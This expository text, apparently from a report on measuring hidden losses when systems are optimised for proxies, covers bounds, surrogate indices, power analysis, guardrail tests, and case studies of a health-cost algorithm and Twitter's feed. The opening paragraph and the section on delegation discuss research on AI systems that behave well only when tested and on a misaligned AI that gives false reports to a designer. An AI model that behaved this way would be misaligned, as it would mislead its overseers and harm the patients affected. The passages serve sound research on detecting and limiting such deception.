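Developers can get close to zero by testing on a random sample of real conversations. In *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen develop a related idea for AI systems that might behave well only when tested. As Fudenberg and Liang (2025) summarise it in *Friend or Foe*, the developer mixes tests with real tasks without revealing which is which. If the AI cannot remember earlier tasks and there are enough tests, a misaligned AI either reveals that it is misaligned or behaves well to avoid detection.

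All of this assumes that the developer can recognise a bad result on sight. A random sample of tutoring sessions would show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether the pupils learned anything from it.

### What assumptions buy

The weakest useful assumption is that the outcome has a known range. A success rate lies between 0 and 100%, so with no other information, the effect of the new version lies between −100 and +100 percentage points. If the company knows that 40% succeed with the old version, the effect lies between −40 and +60. Whatever the old rate, the range includes zero, because the new version might do as well as the old one.

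Bounds of this kind are named after the economist Charles Manski, and they become informative once the company tests most pupils under both versions. Suppose 90% of each group take the later test, and 50% of those tested pass with the new version, compared with 30% with the old one. The missing 10% might all have passed or all have failed, so the true pass rate is between 45% and 55% for the new version and between 27% and 37% for the old one. The effect of the new version is therefore between +8 and +28 percentage points. If only 80% of each group take the test, the range is −4 to +36 points, and the new version could be better or worse than the old one. The range is twice as wide as the share of pupils missing from each group. The bounds are this wide because they require no assumption about who skipped the test.

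A logical link between a proxy and an outcome can put a limit on the outcome even if nobody measured it. For example, users must visit a site to buy from it. If 5% of users bought something under an old advert and only 4% visit the site under a new one, purchases have fallen by at least 1 percentage point. Thumbs-up clicks have no such link to learning, so the company has to assume one.

One way to do this is to write the effect on later success as

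k × (effect on approval) + δ

where *k* is how much later success rises with approval and δ is the effect that bypasses approval. In the tutoring example *k* is 0.4, because pupils who approve of the old version succeed 40 points more often than the others. The 20-point rise in approval then predicts a gain of 8 points. As with the surrogate index, the company can limit δ to at most *b* in either direction. A sensitivity analysis shows how the answer changes with *b*.

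| Largest bypassing effect, *b* (points) | Range if *k* = 0.4 | Range if *k* is between 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8 | +4 to +12 |
| 3 | +5 to +11 | +1 to +15 |
| 8 | 0 to +16 | −4 to +20 |
| 14 | −6 to +22 | −10 to +26 |

The flattering world has a δ of −14, so it appears only in the last row. The most useful number is the smallest *b* that puts the sign in doubt, which is 8 points if *k* is known and 4 if it is not. Teachers can then debate whether flattery could reduce learning by that much among pupils who would give the same rating.

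We can't estimate *b* from the data, so the best guide is probably the company's own history. If the company tested later learning for some past versions, and the effect estimated from approval was always within 2 points of the true effect, a *b* of 8 seems larger than necessary. That is less clear if the company has since tuned the chatbot much harder for approval.

Liu and Ghassami (2026) point out in *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* that when the range includes zero, the data and assumptions do not determine the best decision. They can still inform it. If the range is −4 to +20, launching the new version could lower the outcome by at most 4 points, while keeping the old one could miss a gain of up to 20. A company that wanted to minimise its largest possible regret would launch. That rule ignores which end of the range is more likely, and it treats a missed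 gain as equal to a decline of the same size, which a school might not accept.

### Combining records that share a proxy

Sometimes no dataset records both the treatment and the outcome, but one records the treatment with a proxy for the outcome, and another records the proxy with the outcome itself. Li (2026), in *Econometric Inference with Machine-Learned Proxies*, works out what the two datasets imply together. One application is a study of American clean-air standards, whose data contain machine-learned estimates of pollution in each census tract but not the true concentrations. A separate validation sample with both the estimates and true readings would show how the two are related.

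Suppose a school tests a random sample of the pupils from the tutoring company's experiment a month later. It records which pupils had approved of the session, but not which version each one used. Half of the pupils used each version, so 60% approved overall. Suppose also 95% of those who approved pass the test, and 5% of the others do.

If approval predicted success perfectly, the effect would be 20 points. It could be smaller or larger because 3% of all pupils approved but failed, and 2% succeeded without approving. Half of the pupils used each version, so if everyone who approved but failed used the new version, its success rate is 6 points lower than its approval rate. If everyone who succeeded without approving used the old version, they add 4 points to its success rate. The effect is then +10 points. The opposite allocation gives +30, so we can conclude that the new version helps without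 assuming anything about how it affects success other than through approval.

With a weaker proxy, the same calculation is nearly useless. If 50% of those who approved pass and 20% of the others do, the range runs from −56 to +76 points. Assuming the surrogacy condition would give a single estimate of +6 points, but nearly all of that precision would come from the assumption. Li stresses that the bounds are still correct when the proxy is poor, only wider.

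They still depend on the stability condition, however. If the school had tested its pupils before the new version existed, its results would fit both the case where the new version flatters pupils and the case where it teaches them.

### Measurements with errors

An error-prone record is also better than none. Liu and Ghassami study a case where the measurement error is in a variable that affects who gets treated, not in the outcome. For example, doctors might decide whom to treat by how ill patients are, while the data contain only a rough triage category. A comparison of treated and untreated patients then mixes up the effect of treatment with differences in severity. They prove that the average outcome under treatment is not identified by constructing two models that fit the same data but give different values for that average.

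Liu and Ghassami then derive bounds on the average outcome that the untreated patients would have had with treatment. Their main assumption is that some reweighting of the treated patients by triage category would reproduce the true severity mix of the untreated ones. Suppose that among treated patients, 80% of those in the mild category recovered, 60% in the moderate category and 40% in the severe one. Under their assumptions, the missing average is a weighted average of these three rates. The weights are unknown, but the average must lie between 40% and 80%, instead of anywhere from 0 to 100%.

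When the error is in the outcome itself, the crucial question is whether the treatment changes the error. Suppose users report whether a chatbot solved their problem, a fraction *f* of those whose problem remains wrongly say yes, and a fraction *g* of those whose problem is solved wrongly say no. The true success rate is then

(reported rate − f) / (1 − f − g)

If *f* (the share of failures reported as successes) and *g* (the share of successes reported as failures) are the same for both versions and add up to less than 1, the true effect has the same sign as the reported effect and is larger. But suppose reported success rises from 60% to 70%, and *f* and *g* are both 10% for the old version. If the new version is so reassuring that *f* rises to 40% while *g* stays at 10%, true success has fallen from 62.5% to 60%. If the developer knows only that the new *f* is between 10% and 40%, the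 true effect could be anywhere from −2.5 to +12.5 points. Checking a few hundred reports of success against what happened would narrow that range much more than collecting further reports.

### Checking proxies against one another

Comparing several imperfect proxies can reveal a problem that none would reveal alone. If the new tutoring chatbot raises approval but pupils come back more often with the same question, at least one of these measures is a misleading sign of learning. Agreement between proxies is weaker evidence about learning, because flattery could raise both approval and return visits.

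Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns one such comparison into a statistical test. An algorithm may predict something other than what its designers intended. For instance, a British welfare department wanted to detect fraud, but its proxy was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, and some inaccuracies are honest mistakes. Evaluating the algorithm against the same proxy would not reveal the difference.

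Coston's test needs one or more permissible proxies for the true outcome and one impermissible proxy, which the algorithm should not be predicting. For a university admissions algorithm, the permissible proxies might be grades and later employment, and the impermissible proxy might be gender. The test recalibrates the algorithm's score for each proxy, so that differences in how common the proxies are do not distort the comparison, and then compares the average prediction errors. The algorithm passes only if there is good evidence that it predicts every permissible proxy better than the impermissible one. With errors of 0.18 for grades, 0.20 for employment and 0.24 for gender, it could pass. If the impermissible proxy were instead race, with an error of 0.19, the algorithm would fail because it would be predicting race better than employment.

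On real admissions data, the test showed that the algorithm predicted the permissible proxies better than it predicted gender, but the test could not show the same for race. Coston treats such a failure as inconclusive, because there may have been too little data to detect a real difference.

Passing the test is also only limited evidence about whether there is a loss. An algorithm that accurately reproduces past hiring decisions could pass by predicting them better than it predicts gender, and still carry over any bias they contain. The test is most useful before deployment, as an easy way to catch an algorithm that has learned the wrong target altogether.

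### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

So far, the system has been indifferent to the unmeasured outcome. The economists Fudenberg and Liang consider an AI that might work against the person relying on it. In their 2025 example, a treatment helps 40% of patients. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks what share of each group the treatment would help.

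| | Smaller group (40% of patients) | Larger group (60% of patients) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the treatment helps | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| What a misaligned AI reports | 0% | 67% | 40% |

The false report is consistent with the two things the designer knows, the size of each group and the overall rate of 40%. The designer therefore treats the whole larger group and ends up with −0.6, compared with +0.4 after an honest report and 0 without the AI. A trial that recorded results separately for each group would expose the lie, but the designer has not run one.

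In the revised version, *Friend or Foe* (2026), the designer can fix the share of patients who get the treatment, while the AI chooses which patients, and can also limit how informative the AI's inputs are. Fudenberg and Liang describe each design by its best case, in which the inputs are useful and the AI is aligned, and its worst case, in which the AI works against the designer and the unknown facts are also unfavourable. In the example, fixing the share at 40% improves the worst case from −0.6 to −0.4.

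Their main worked example has one group of patients, and 4/9 of them would benefit. The designer weights the worst case by 5/8 and the best case by 3/8.

| Design | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI with unrestricted inputs | 4/9 | +0.44 | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| AI with restricted inputs | 1/6 | +0.17 | −0.06 | +0.03 |

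With unrestricted inputs, a limit on the treatment rate reduces the possible loss, but it reduces the possible gain in proportion. Treating half as many patients would halve both the best case and the worst case. The possible gain and the possible loss remain equal, so a designer who puts more than half the weight on the worst case does better without the AI.

Restricting the inputs changes the ratio of gain to loss to three to one. The inputs may identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not any set of patients in which fewer than a third would benefit. A misaligned AI that fills the quota as badly as it can must then still include some patients whom the treatment helps. When most patients in a group would benefit, the restriction is reversed, and the inputs may identify patients who clearly would not benefit but not those who are almost certain to.

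In the model, the designer gains most from using the AI in groups where the treatment is about as likely to help as not. In an example with three age groups, the treatment helps 10% of the oldest patients, 70% of the middle group and 4/9 of the youngest. Fudenberg and Liang's formulas imply that a designer stops using the AI for the oldest once the weight on the worst case reaches 0.56, for the middle group at 0.71 and for the youngest at 0.90.

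These results depend on knowing a good deal about the true outcome. Someone must have measured the success rate in each group without the AI. A designer also probably can't be sure that an input cannot pick out patients with a low chance of benefit unless someone has measured outcomes broken down by that input. Fudenberg and Liang treat the limits as free choices and leave deriving them from real inputs to later work.

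The 2025 version describes a cruder safeguard that requires knowing only what share of patients need the treatment. If that share is 25%, the designer can give the AI an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. The AI cannot claim that most of the larger group needs treatment, because that would contradict the 25% figure, so it can cause the mistreatment of at most 1% of patients. The safeguard also limits how much the AI can benefit patients.

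The worst case assumes an AI whose goal is the exact opposite of the designer's. A feed tuned on clicks doesn't fit that assumption, because clicks and satisfaction often rise together. Fudenberg and Liang leave such partial alignment for future work. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) instead judges delegation by its expected result. It finds that delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational under moderate misalignment, if the AI is accurate enough or can do enough that people cannot, but that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment. The expected result is a more natural standard for ordinary products, but calculating it requires probabilities, which come from judgement when nobody has measured the outcome.

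### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Every method above requires someone to have named the outcome first. An analyst cannot put a bound on lost learning, or choose a *b* for it, until someone considers that a popular tutor might teach less. Coston's test likewise needs a named impermissible proxy. In several of the cases that Coston describes, outsiders discovered the problem. For example, independent investigators found that the British fraud algorithm made more errors for some groups, including by age and disability.

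Open-ended survey questions are a cheap way to find possible harms that the company did not ask about. If 1% of users would mention a harm, 300 randomly sampled answers have a 95% chance of including at least one mention of it. If only 0.1% would mention it, the same chance requires about 3,000 answers. The share of answers that mention a harm is a poor guide to how common it is, because many people who suffer it will write about something else.

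Any user can complain, and collecting complaints costs nothing extra, but complaints come only from people who noticed a problem, blamed the system and chose to write in. Job applicants whom an algorithm wrongly rejects, for example, may not know that an algorithm was used. Comparing complaints between the two halves of a randomised experiment removes only some of this difficulty, because the treatment may change people's willingness to complain. A flattering chatbot could harm more users and still receive fewer complaints.

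Expert review can reveal harms that users cannot see. A teacher who reads tutoring sessions may notice that the chatbot gives away the answer before the pupil has tried, which a grateful pupil is unlikely to report. Experts tend to find the kinds of harm they were trained to look for, so a company learns more from a teacher and a child psychologist than from two teachers.

Comparing the findings of two reviewers who work separately also gives a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, from how many animals are caught in both of two separate catches. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 distinct problems and the other finds 8, with 4 in common. The second reviewer found 4 of the first one's 10, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the problems, there are about 20 in total. The two reviewers found 14 of them, so they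 both missed about 6. The true total is probably higher, because problems that are easy for one reviewer to spot tend to be easy for the other, which inflates the overlap.

Once the company has identified a problem, it can measure it in a random sample of users and apply the methods for partly recorded outcomes. The sample should consist of new users, because if the company picked the problem because it differed greatly between the two versions, part of that difference is luck.

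## How large must a loss be before it can be detected?

An experiment can easily miss a harm even when the company has identified it and records it for every user. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends on the size of the effect, how much the outcome varies between users, and how many users take part.

### The number of users a test needs

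Suppose an experiment gives a new system to *n* users and leaves another *n* with the old one. If the outcome has variance σ² in each group, or arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). By the usual standard, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true effect Δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for *n* gives, for each arm,

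n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 16σ²/Δ²

*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) describes this as a rule of thumb widely used in academia and industry.

On a hypothetical learning app, 10% of users finish a course. The company tunes the app to raise daily sessions and wants to know whether fewer users now finish. Finishing is a yes-or-no outcome, so its variance is p(1 − p), where *p* is the probability of finishing. Here the variance is 0.09.

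| Loss | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|
| Half a point, for everyone | 57,600 |
| Two points, for 5% of users, tested on the average of all users | 1,440,000 |
| Two points, for 5% of users, tested on those users alone | 72,000 |

The two-point fall lowers the overall average by 0.1 points. Because Δ is squared, detecting an effect one fifth as large takes 25 times as many users. If the company names the group in advance, it needs 3,600 group members in each arm, which is how many an arm of 72,000 users contains. In general, naming a group that makes up a share *q* of users reduces the required sample by a factor of 1/*q*, which is 20 here.

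A company that ran the test with 57,600 users per arm would have only about an 8% chance of detecting the 0.1-point fall. If it did get a significant result, the estimated fall would be at least 0.35 points, more than three times the true one. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (2023) finds the same weakness in the rules for stopping a trial early when it seems to be doing harm. Those rules are usually based on the average effect, and in a simulation where the treatment harmed only a minority, they triggered a stop much less often as the minority shrank.

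Rare harms are even harder to detect. A company needs about 1.6 million users in each arm of an experiment to detect a 10% increase in a harm that affects one user in 1,000.

The rule also assumes independent observations. Platforms often assign whole users to an arm but count sessions, and one user's sessions resemble each other. In a small example from Zhou and colleagues, the ordinary calculation gives a requirement of 1,440 sessions per arm, while accounting for the similarity raises it to 949 users, who would produce about 3,986 sessions. On real data, they found that an experiment planned for one week needed four. The same mistake is easy to make when testing a chatbot, because 100 answers to each of 50 prompts make 5,000 answers but provide little information about how it handles other prompts.

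Running a test for longer doesn't always help detect smaller losses, since the variance of some metrics stops falling after about two weeks, according to *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015). A company therefore has to decide beforehand how small a loss it wants to detect. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) recommends basing that decision on results from earlier experiments or, if there are none, on the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

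### Searching for the people who are harmed

Often nobody knows beforehand which users a system harms. Suppose the learning app's developers divide its users into 20 groups of equal size and test each one at the 5% level. If the new version has no effect on anyone, the chance that at least one group shows a significant difference is still 64%. With 57,600 users per arm, each group has 2,880, and the standard error within a group is about 0.8 points. Even with no real effect, the group with the worst result would appear to lose 1.5 points on average, which is hard to tell from a real two-point loss.

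The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the 20 groups and test each at 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% but raises the sample needed to detect the two-point fall from 72,000 per arm to about 137,000. That is still less than a tenth of what a test of the overall average would require, so a company that can list 20 plausible groups should do so.

The correction is much harder to apply when an algorithm searches through thousands of possible combinations of age, device and history. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) describes simulations in which a standard decision tree reported subgroups every time, even when none existed. *Assessing effect heterogeneity of a randomized treatment using conditional inference trees* (2019) found that trees fitted to the estimates of a causal forest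 also kept splitting when the treatment had the same effect on everyone.

Splitting the sample, as honest causal forests do, solves this. The analyst searches one half of the data freely and tests the chosen group on the other half, which brings the chance of a false alarm back to 5%. This holds only if the analyst tests a single group in the second half. Testing ten there raises the chance of at least one false alarm back to 40%.

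Splitting the sample reduces statistical power. With 144,000 users per arm in the learning app's experiment, 72,000 could be used for the search and the rest for the test. A search limited to the 20 groups would pick the right one about 80% of the time, and the test would then confirm the loss about 80% of the time, so roughly 64% of experiments would succeed. Testing all 20 groups on the full sample at the stricter significance level would succeed a little more than 80% of the time. Splitting therefore makes most sense for open-ended searches. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) likewise describes splitting as free of assumptions but liable to miss real differences.

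*Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* reanalysed a medical trial that measured patients' counts of CD4 immune cells, and found no subgroups that responded differently to treatment. In simulated trials with the same amount of noise, its method reported a false subgroup only 2% of the time. But it started to find a real one only when the difference in effect between patients reached twice the trial's average effect, and at three times the average it succeeded in about half of the simulations. The original result is therefore evidence against very large differences between patients, but does not rule out moderate ones.

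### Detecting a loss through early signals

When outcomes arrive late, an analyst can gain power by also using early signals. Chen compared seven ways of doing this in simulations. The table shows results for 10,000 users when the final outcome is known for a random fifth of them. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true effect, so it should be about 95%.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Reduction in typical error if the surrogate is valid | Coverage if 20% of the effect bypasses the surrogate |
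|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | Compares the two arms among users whose outcome is known | None (baseline) | 95.8% |
| Naive surrogate | Multiplies the effect on the surrogate by a simple slope | Not comparable (8% bias) | 81.9% |
| Surrogate index | Predicts every user's outcome from early signals | 2.9 times | 68.2% |
| Composite proxy | Weights the effects on surrogates using past experiments | 3.2 times | 66.4% |
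| PPI++ | Corrects the predictions with known outcomes | 1.4 times | 95.5% |
| AIPW | Adds each known prediction error, divided by the chance of knowing it | 1.4 times | 95.6% |
| Hybrid | Averages the index and PPI++, favouring PPI++ as they diverge | About 2 times | 93.4% |

Methods that assume the surrogate is valid gain the most precision, but they also lose the most coverage when that assumption is wrong. In one simulation, users enrolled over four weeks and each outcome took two weeks to arrive. At a review after two and a half weeks, an analysis using only the known outcomes detected the effect 37% of the time, compared with 61% for PPI++ and 99.7% for a valid surrogate index. PPI++ shortened the wait by about half a week and the surrogate index by three and a half weeks.

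Chen repeated the comparison in eleven settings, though not every method ran in every one.

| Setting | Main result |
|---|---|
| Valid surrogate | The index is the most precise method that needs no past experiments |
| Part of the effect bypasses the surrogate | Index coverage falls to 2% when the share is 40%, and to zero at 60% |
| Surrogate matters only for some users | Index coverage is 41% |
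| Link has changed since the index was fitted | Index coverage is 31% after the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Few known outcomes | If the surrogate affects whose outcome is known, using known outcomes alone understates the effect by 5% to 9%; AIPW stays within 2% |
| 200 small experiments | The index forgoes 40% of the attainable gain, PPI++ 74% |
| Three surrogates | The index still works well |
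| Curved link between surrogate and outcome | The index still works well |
| Surrogate moves against the outcome | The index estimates −0.09 when the true effect is +0.41 |
| Curved link, and 20% of the effect bypasses the surrogate | The index is 19% too low |
| Only the earliest users have known outcomes | If the effect grows during enrolment, every method tested is at least a third too low |

In the setting with 200 experiments, a company might knowingly choose the riskier method, launching by the index, because it brings in more value overall. PPI++ misses many good changes when few outcomes are known. When Chen made the surrogate point the wrong way in 10% of the experiments, launching by the index still lost less of the attainable gain than PPI++ did (55% against 72%). But harmful launches under the index rose from 0.23 to 3.16 per 200 experiments, while those under PPI++ stayed below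 one, and the total value of launches does not show this difference.

### Violations that ruin an estimate but escape the test

A gap between PPI++ and the surrogate index can be a warning that the surrogate is failing. Chen measured how often a test of that gap detects an effect δ that bypasses the surrogate. The scale is the share of the total effect that does so:

ρ = δ / (0.15 + δ)

where 0.15 is the part of the effect that passes through the surrogate. At ρ = 0.2, for instance, δ is 0.0375 and the index misses a fifth of the true effect.

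Chen treats the index as damaged once fewer than 90% of its intervals contain the true effect, and a violation as detectable once the test flags it more than half the time. With 10,000 users, damage starts at ρ = 0.09 and detection at 0.37. With 100,000 users, damage starts at 0.03 and detection at 0.16. Between those values, the index's intervals are misleading and the test usually misses the violation. At ρ = 0.2 with 10,000 users, for example, only 68% of the intervals contain the true effect, and the test flags the violation in about 14% of simulations.

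Some violations are large enough to lower the index's coverage but too small for the test to detect reliably, because the index is much less noisy than the gap the test uses. With 10,000 users, the index has a standard error of about 0.024, and a bias of only 0.65 standard errors, or a δ of 0.016, is enough to lower coverage to 90%. The test uses the gap between the index and PPI++, which includes the noise in PPI++ and has a standard error of about 0.045. The gap has to reach 1.96 times that, or 0.089, to be significant half of the time. Ten times as many users would shrink both standard errors by a factor of about 3.2, so the range between 0.016 and 0.089 would move towards smaller violations but wouldn't disappear. Chen claims this range for one simulated setting, and it would differ in others.

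"Damage" here means an overconfident interval, which may not lead to a bad decision. At ρ = 0.03, the index is off by 3% of the effect, and hardly any launch decision would depend on an error that small. δ would have to be below −0.15 to turn the apparent gain of 0.15 into a loss. By the same calculation, the test would catch a violation of that size about 90% of the time with 10,000 users, but less than 20% with 1,000.

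Even when the test finds no problem, that does not justify using the index. Chen simulated analysts who reported the index's interval unless the test found a problem, and their intervals contained the true effect only about 70% of the time at both ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4. Chen recommends choosing PPI++ as the main analysis in advance, provided the labelled sample is random and large enough, and using the test only as a warning.

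Two public marketing datasets show the same problem with real outcomes. In the Hillstrom experiment, a retailer sent emails to a random two thirds of 64,000 customers. The emails raised the share who visited the site from 10.6% to 16.7% and the share who bought something from 0.57% to 1.07%. They also raised the share of visitors who bought, from 5.4% to 6.4%. The surrogate index does not capture this last increase because it applies a single purchase rate to all visitors. Multiplying the 6.1 points of extra visits by the pooled rate of about 6.2% gives 0.37 points of extra purchases, but the actual increase was 0.50 points.

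In each of 500 random splits, Chen hid the purchases of 80% of customers and tried to recover the full-sample result. The surrogate index had 24.9% bias and 7.2% coverage, and the test rejected on only 11% of the splits. PPI++ was nearly unbiased, but its typical error was only 3% smaller than when using the known purchases alone.

The corrected Criteo data, which cover nearly 14 million users, have the same flaw on a larger scale. Adverts raised the purchase rate among visitors from 5.1% to 6.4%, and the index underestimated the effect by 49%. Chen also drew smaller samples from these data.

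| Users | Index coverage | Test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 27% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 20% |
| 300,000 | 0% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 56% |
| 3,000,000 | 0% | 100% |

In both datasets the index understated a gain. If the treatment had made visitors less likely to buy, the same flaw would have made the index understate the loss, and at most of these sample sizes the test would probably have missed that too.

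PPI++ also had trouble with small samples. Its coverage was 85% with 30,000 users, because a fifth of them had known outcomes and only 15% of those were in the control group. At a purchase rate of about 0.2%, these control users would make about two purchases, far too few for the usual normal approximation.

### Why "no significant harm" is weak evidence

Suppose the learning app runs a test with 5,000 users per arm, and the share who finish a course falls by 0.3 percentage points. The standard error is 0.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to +0.9. The fall is not significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of more than a point, or over a tenth of all completions. A report that said only that the test found no harm would leave out this possibility, and the smaller the test, the larger the losses it can miss.

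The ordinary test assumes no harm unless there is strong evidence of it, whereas a non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is worse by at least some margin, and the company has to produce evidence against that. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how Spotify uses non-inferiority tests for guardrail metrics, which are outcomes that a change is not meant to improve but must not damage much. In the paper's example, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes are the guardrail, in case people switch from podcasts to music.

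With a margin of half a point, the learning app passes only if the lower limit of its estimate is above −0.5. The small test fails. A test with 57,600 users per arm and an estimated fall of 0.1 points passes, since its one-sided 95% limit is −0.39. If the new version really is harmless, a test with about 44,500 users per arm has an 80% chance of passing. The team that wants to launch is now responsible for collecting enough data.

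Spotify also checks every metric for a significant decline, because a very large test can show that a loss is real and still smaller than the margin. It recommends a launch only if

- at least one success metric improves significantly,
- every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test,
- no metric gets significantly worse, and
- the checks on the experiment itself find no fault.

If a change must pass every guardrail, the company doesn't need a stricter significance level for the guardrails, because a change that breaches one margin passes that guardrail at most 5% of the time, however many others there are. But each added guardrail gives a harmless change another chance to fail. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless change passes all of them less than 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the acceptable chance of wrongly rejecting a good change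 among the tests. To keep 80% power for a rule with ten guardrails and a success metric, each test needs about 98% power, which takes about 2.3 times as many users as 80% power does.

The result of a non-inferiority test depends on its margin, the largest loss the test treats as acceptable. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) applies these tests to image generators that score their own output. It sets the margin at half the measured benefit of the comparison treatment or twice the standard error of the baseline score, whichever is larger. Basing the margin on a known benefit is sensible, but basing it on the standard error has the odd result that noisier data allow a larger loss.

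A guardrail can also miss the loss described at the start of this section. A two-point fall among 5% of users lowers the average by 0.1 points, and with 57,600 users per arm and a half-point margin, a launch that caused it would pass about 73% of the time. Twenty launches that each lowered the average by 0.1 points would lower it by two points in total, even if no single test showed a problem. Guardrails on named groups would help detect losses concentrated among a few users, and keeping one group of users on the old version for a year would help detect losses that accumulate across launches.

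Some companies do not automatically reject a change that breaches a guardrail. *AgentX* (2026) describes a recommender system that AI agents develop and test, in which such changes go to human reviewers, who can still approve them if the decline is moderate and the gain elsewhere is large enough. This avoids rejecting good changes because of a noisy metric. It also makes the outcome depend on how the company weighs the gain against the loss, and on whether the gain is real or only in the proxy.

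### The conditions for detecting a loss

A large sample is useful only if the experiment satisfies several other conditions.

- *Users get the system at random.* Otherwise differences between the users mix with the system's effect, however large the sample.
- *Every kind of user has some chance of getting each version.* Otherwise a loss among some users cannot show up.
- *Someone records the outcome, for everyone or for a random sample.* Without any record, the answer depends on assumptions and is usually only a range.
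- *The test lasts long enough.* A month was too short in Facebook's test of ranking without quality terms. Early results can also mislead when the effect changes during enrolment. In Chen's simulation of this, known outcomes from the earliest fifth of users understated the average effect by about a third, and no check of users' characteristics would have revealed the error.
- *Each arm has enough labelled events.* For rare outcomes, the number of purchases, complaints or injuries matters more than the number of users, as the Criteo sample with about two purchases in its control group shows.
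- *Users in one arm have little effect on those in the other.* If a ranking rule encourages people to post worse material and everyone sees it, both arms get worse and the difference between them may be zero. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) tests a method for such cases that can decline to select any version.
- *Nobody optimises the system against the measurement.* A guardrail metric that becomes part of the training reward is another proxy. Repeated testing can have a similar effect even if the metric never enters training. Suppose a team tries 20 versions in separate experiments, and each one lowers the outcome by exactly the permitted margin. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does. If the team launches that version, only a new measurement on users who took no part in the choice is likely to reveal the loss.

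## What losses have been measured in ranking, targeting and allocation systems?

Few studies of working systems meet all of these conditions. Some rely on records from ordinary use, and others are large experiments that measured one outcome well but did not measure the one people cared about most.

### Extra care for patients with high predicted costs

American health systems buy algorithms to identify patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Health systems applied it to about 70 million patients a year, according to *dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study. The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's future care as a proxy for their need. The researchers compared this prediction with patients' actual health, measured by active chronic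 conditions and signs of uncontrolled illness.

At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Because of unequal access to care, health systems spend less on Black patients, so a Black patient has to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's care costs $2,000 per chronic condition for White patients and $1,500 for Black patients, and that the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000. A White patient qualifies with three conditions and a Black patient with four. The real algorithm predicted costs accurately. The error lies in choosing cost as the target, so predicting it more precisely would not help.

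Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected for extra help by an algorithm trained to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would rise to 46.5% if patients with the same score had the same needs. If the number of places is fixed, about 29 in every 100 would then go to different people, and the cost-based algorithm selected 62% fewer Black patients than would be selected without the disparity.

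The 46.5% is the share in a corrected selection, and a model retrained to predict illness might not reach it. The model would make its own errors, and the illness recorded in medical files may also depend on access to care.

The study also measured only who was selected, not what the extra help achieved. Estimating the health lost through misallocated places would require knowing the programme's effect on patients at each level of need. The loss is large if the sickest patients gain most from the programme, but small if the programme does little for anyone, however unfair the selection. Researchers studying targeting have since examined this question. For example, Sharma and Wilder compared choosing people by risk with choosing them by treatment effect in 2025, but their trials did not involve this algorithm.

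### Twitter's ranked feed and what users said they wanted

Researchers could ask Twitter users directly about the true outcome. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited the feed in February 2023, before Twitter became X. Two months later, Twitter was ranking tweets by predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying to or lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

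The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feeds while hiding them from view. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed, as a chronological baseline. Each user then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

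The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expresses | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader feels | +0.27 | +0.37 |

The researchers scored answers to the first question as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. If those scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, for example, the ranked feed's political tweets would score about 0.14 lower, equivalent to 14 in every 100 dropping one step, from yes to indifferent or from indifferent to no. Its tweets overall would score about 0.05 higher.

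Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. The ranked feed clearly raised the proxy, time spent, but only slightly raised the value users placed on what they saw. This looks like a shortfall, but its size is unknown because nobody has worked out how much a minute on Twitter should be worth in survey ratings.

For political tweets, the ranked feed did worse than the baseline (−0.18). The ranking determines both which political tweets people see and how many, but this figure only compares the average political tweet in each feed, so it doesn't measure the loss per user. A feed with one unwelcome political tweet and a feed with six could have the same average.

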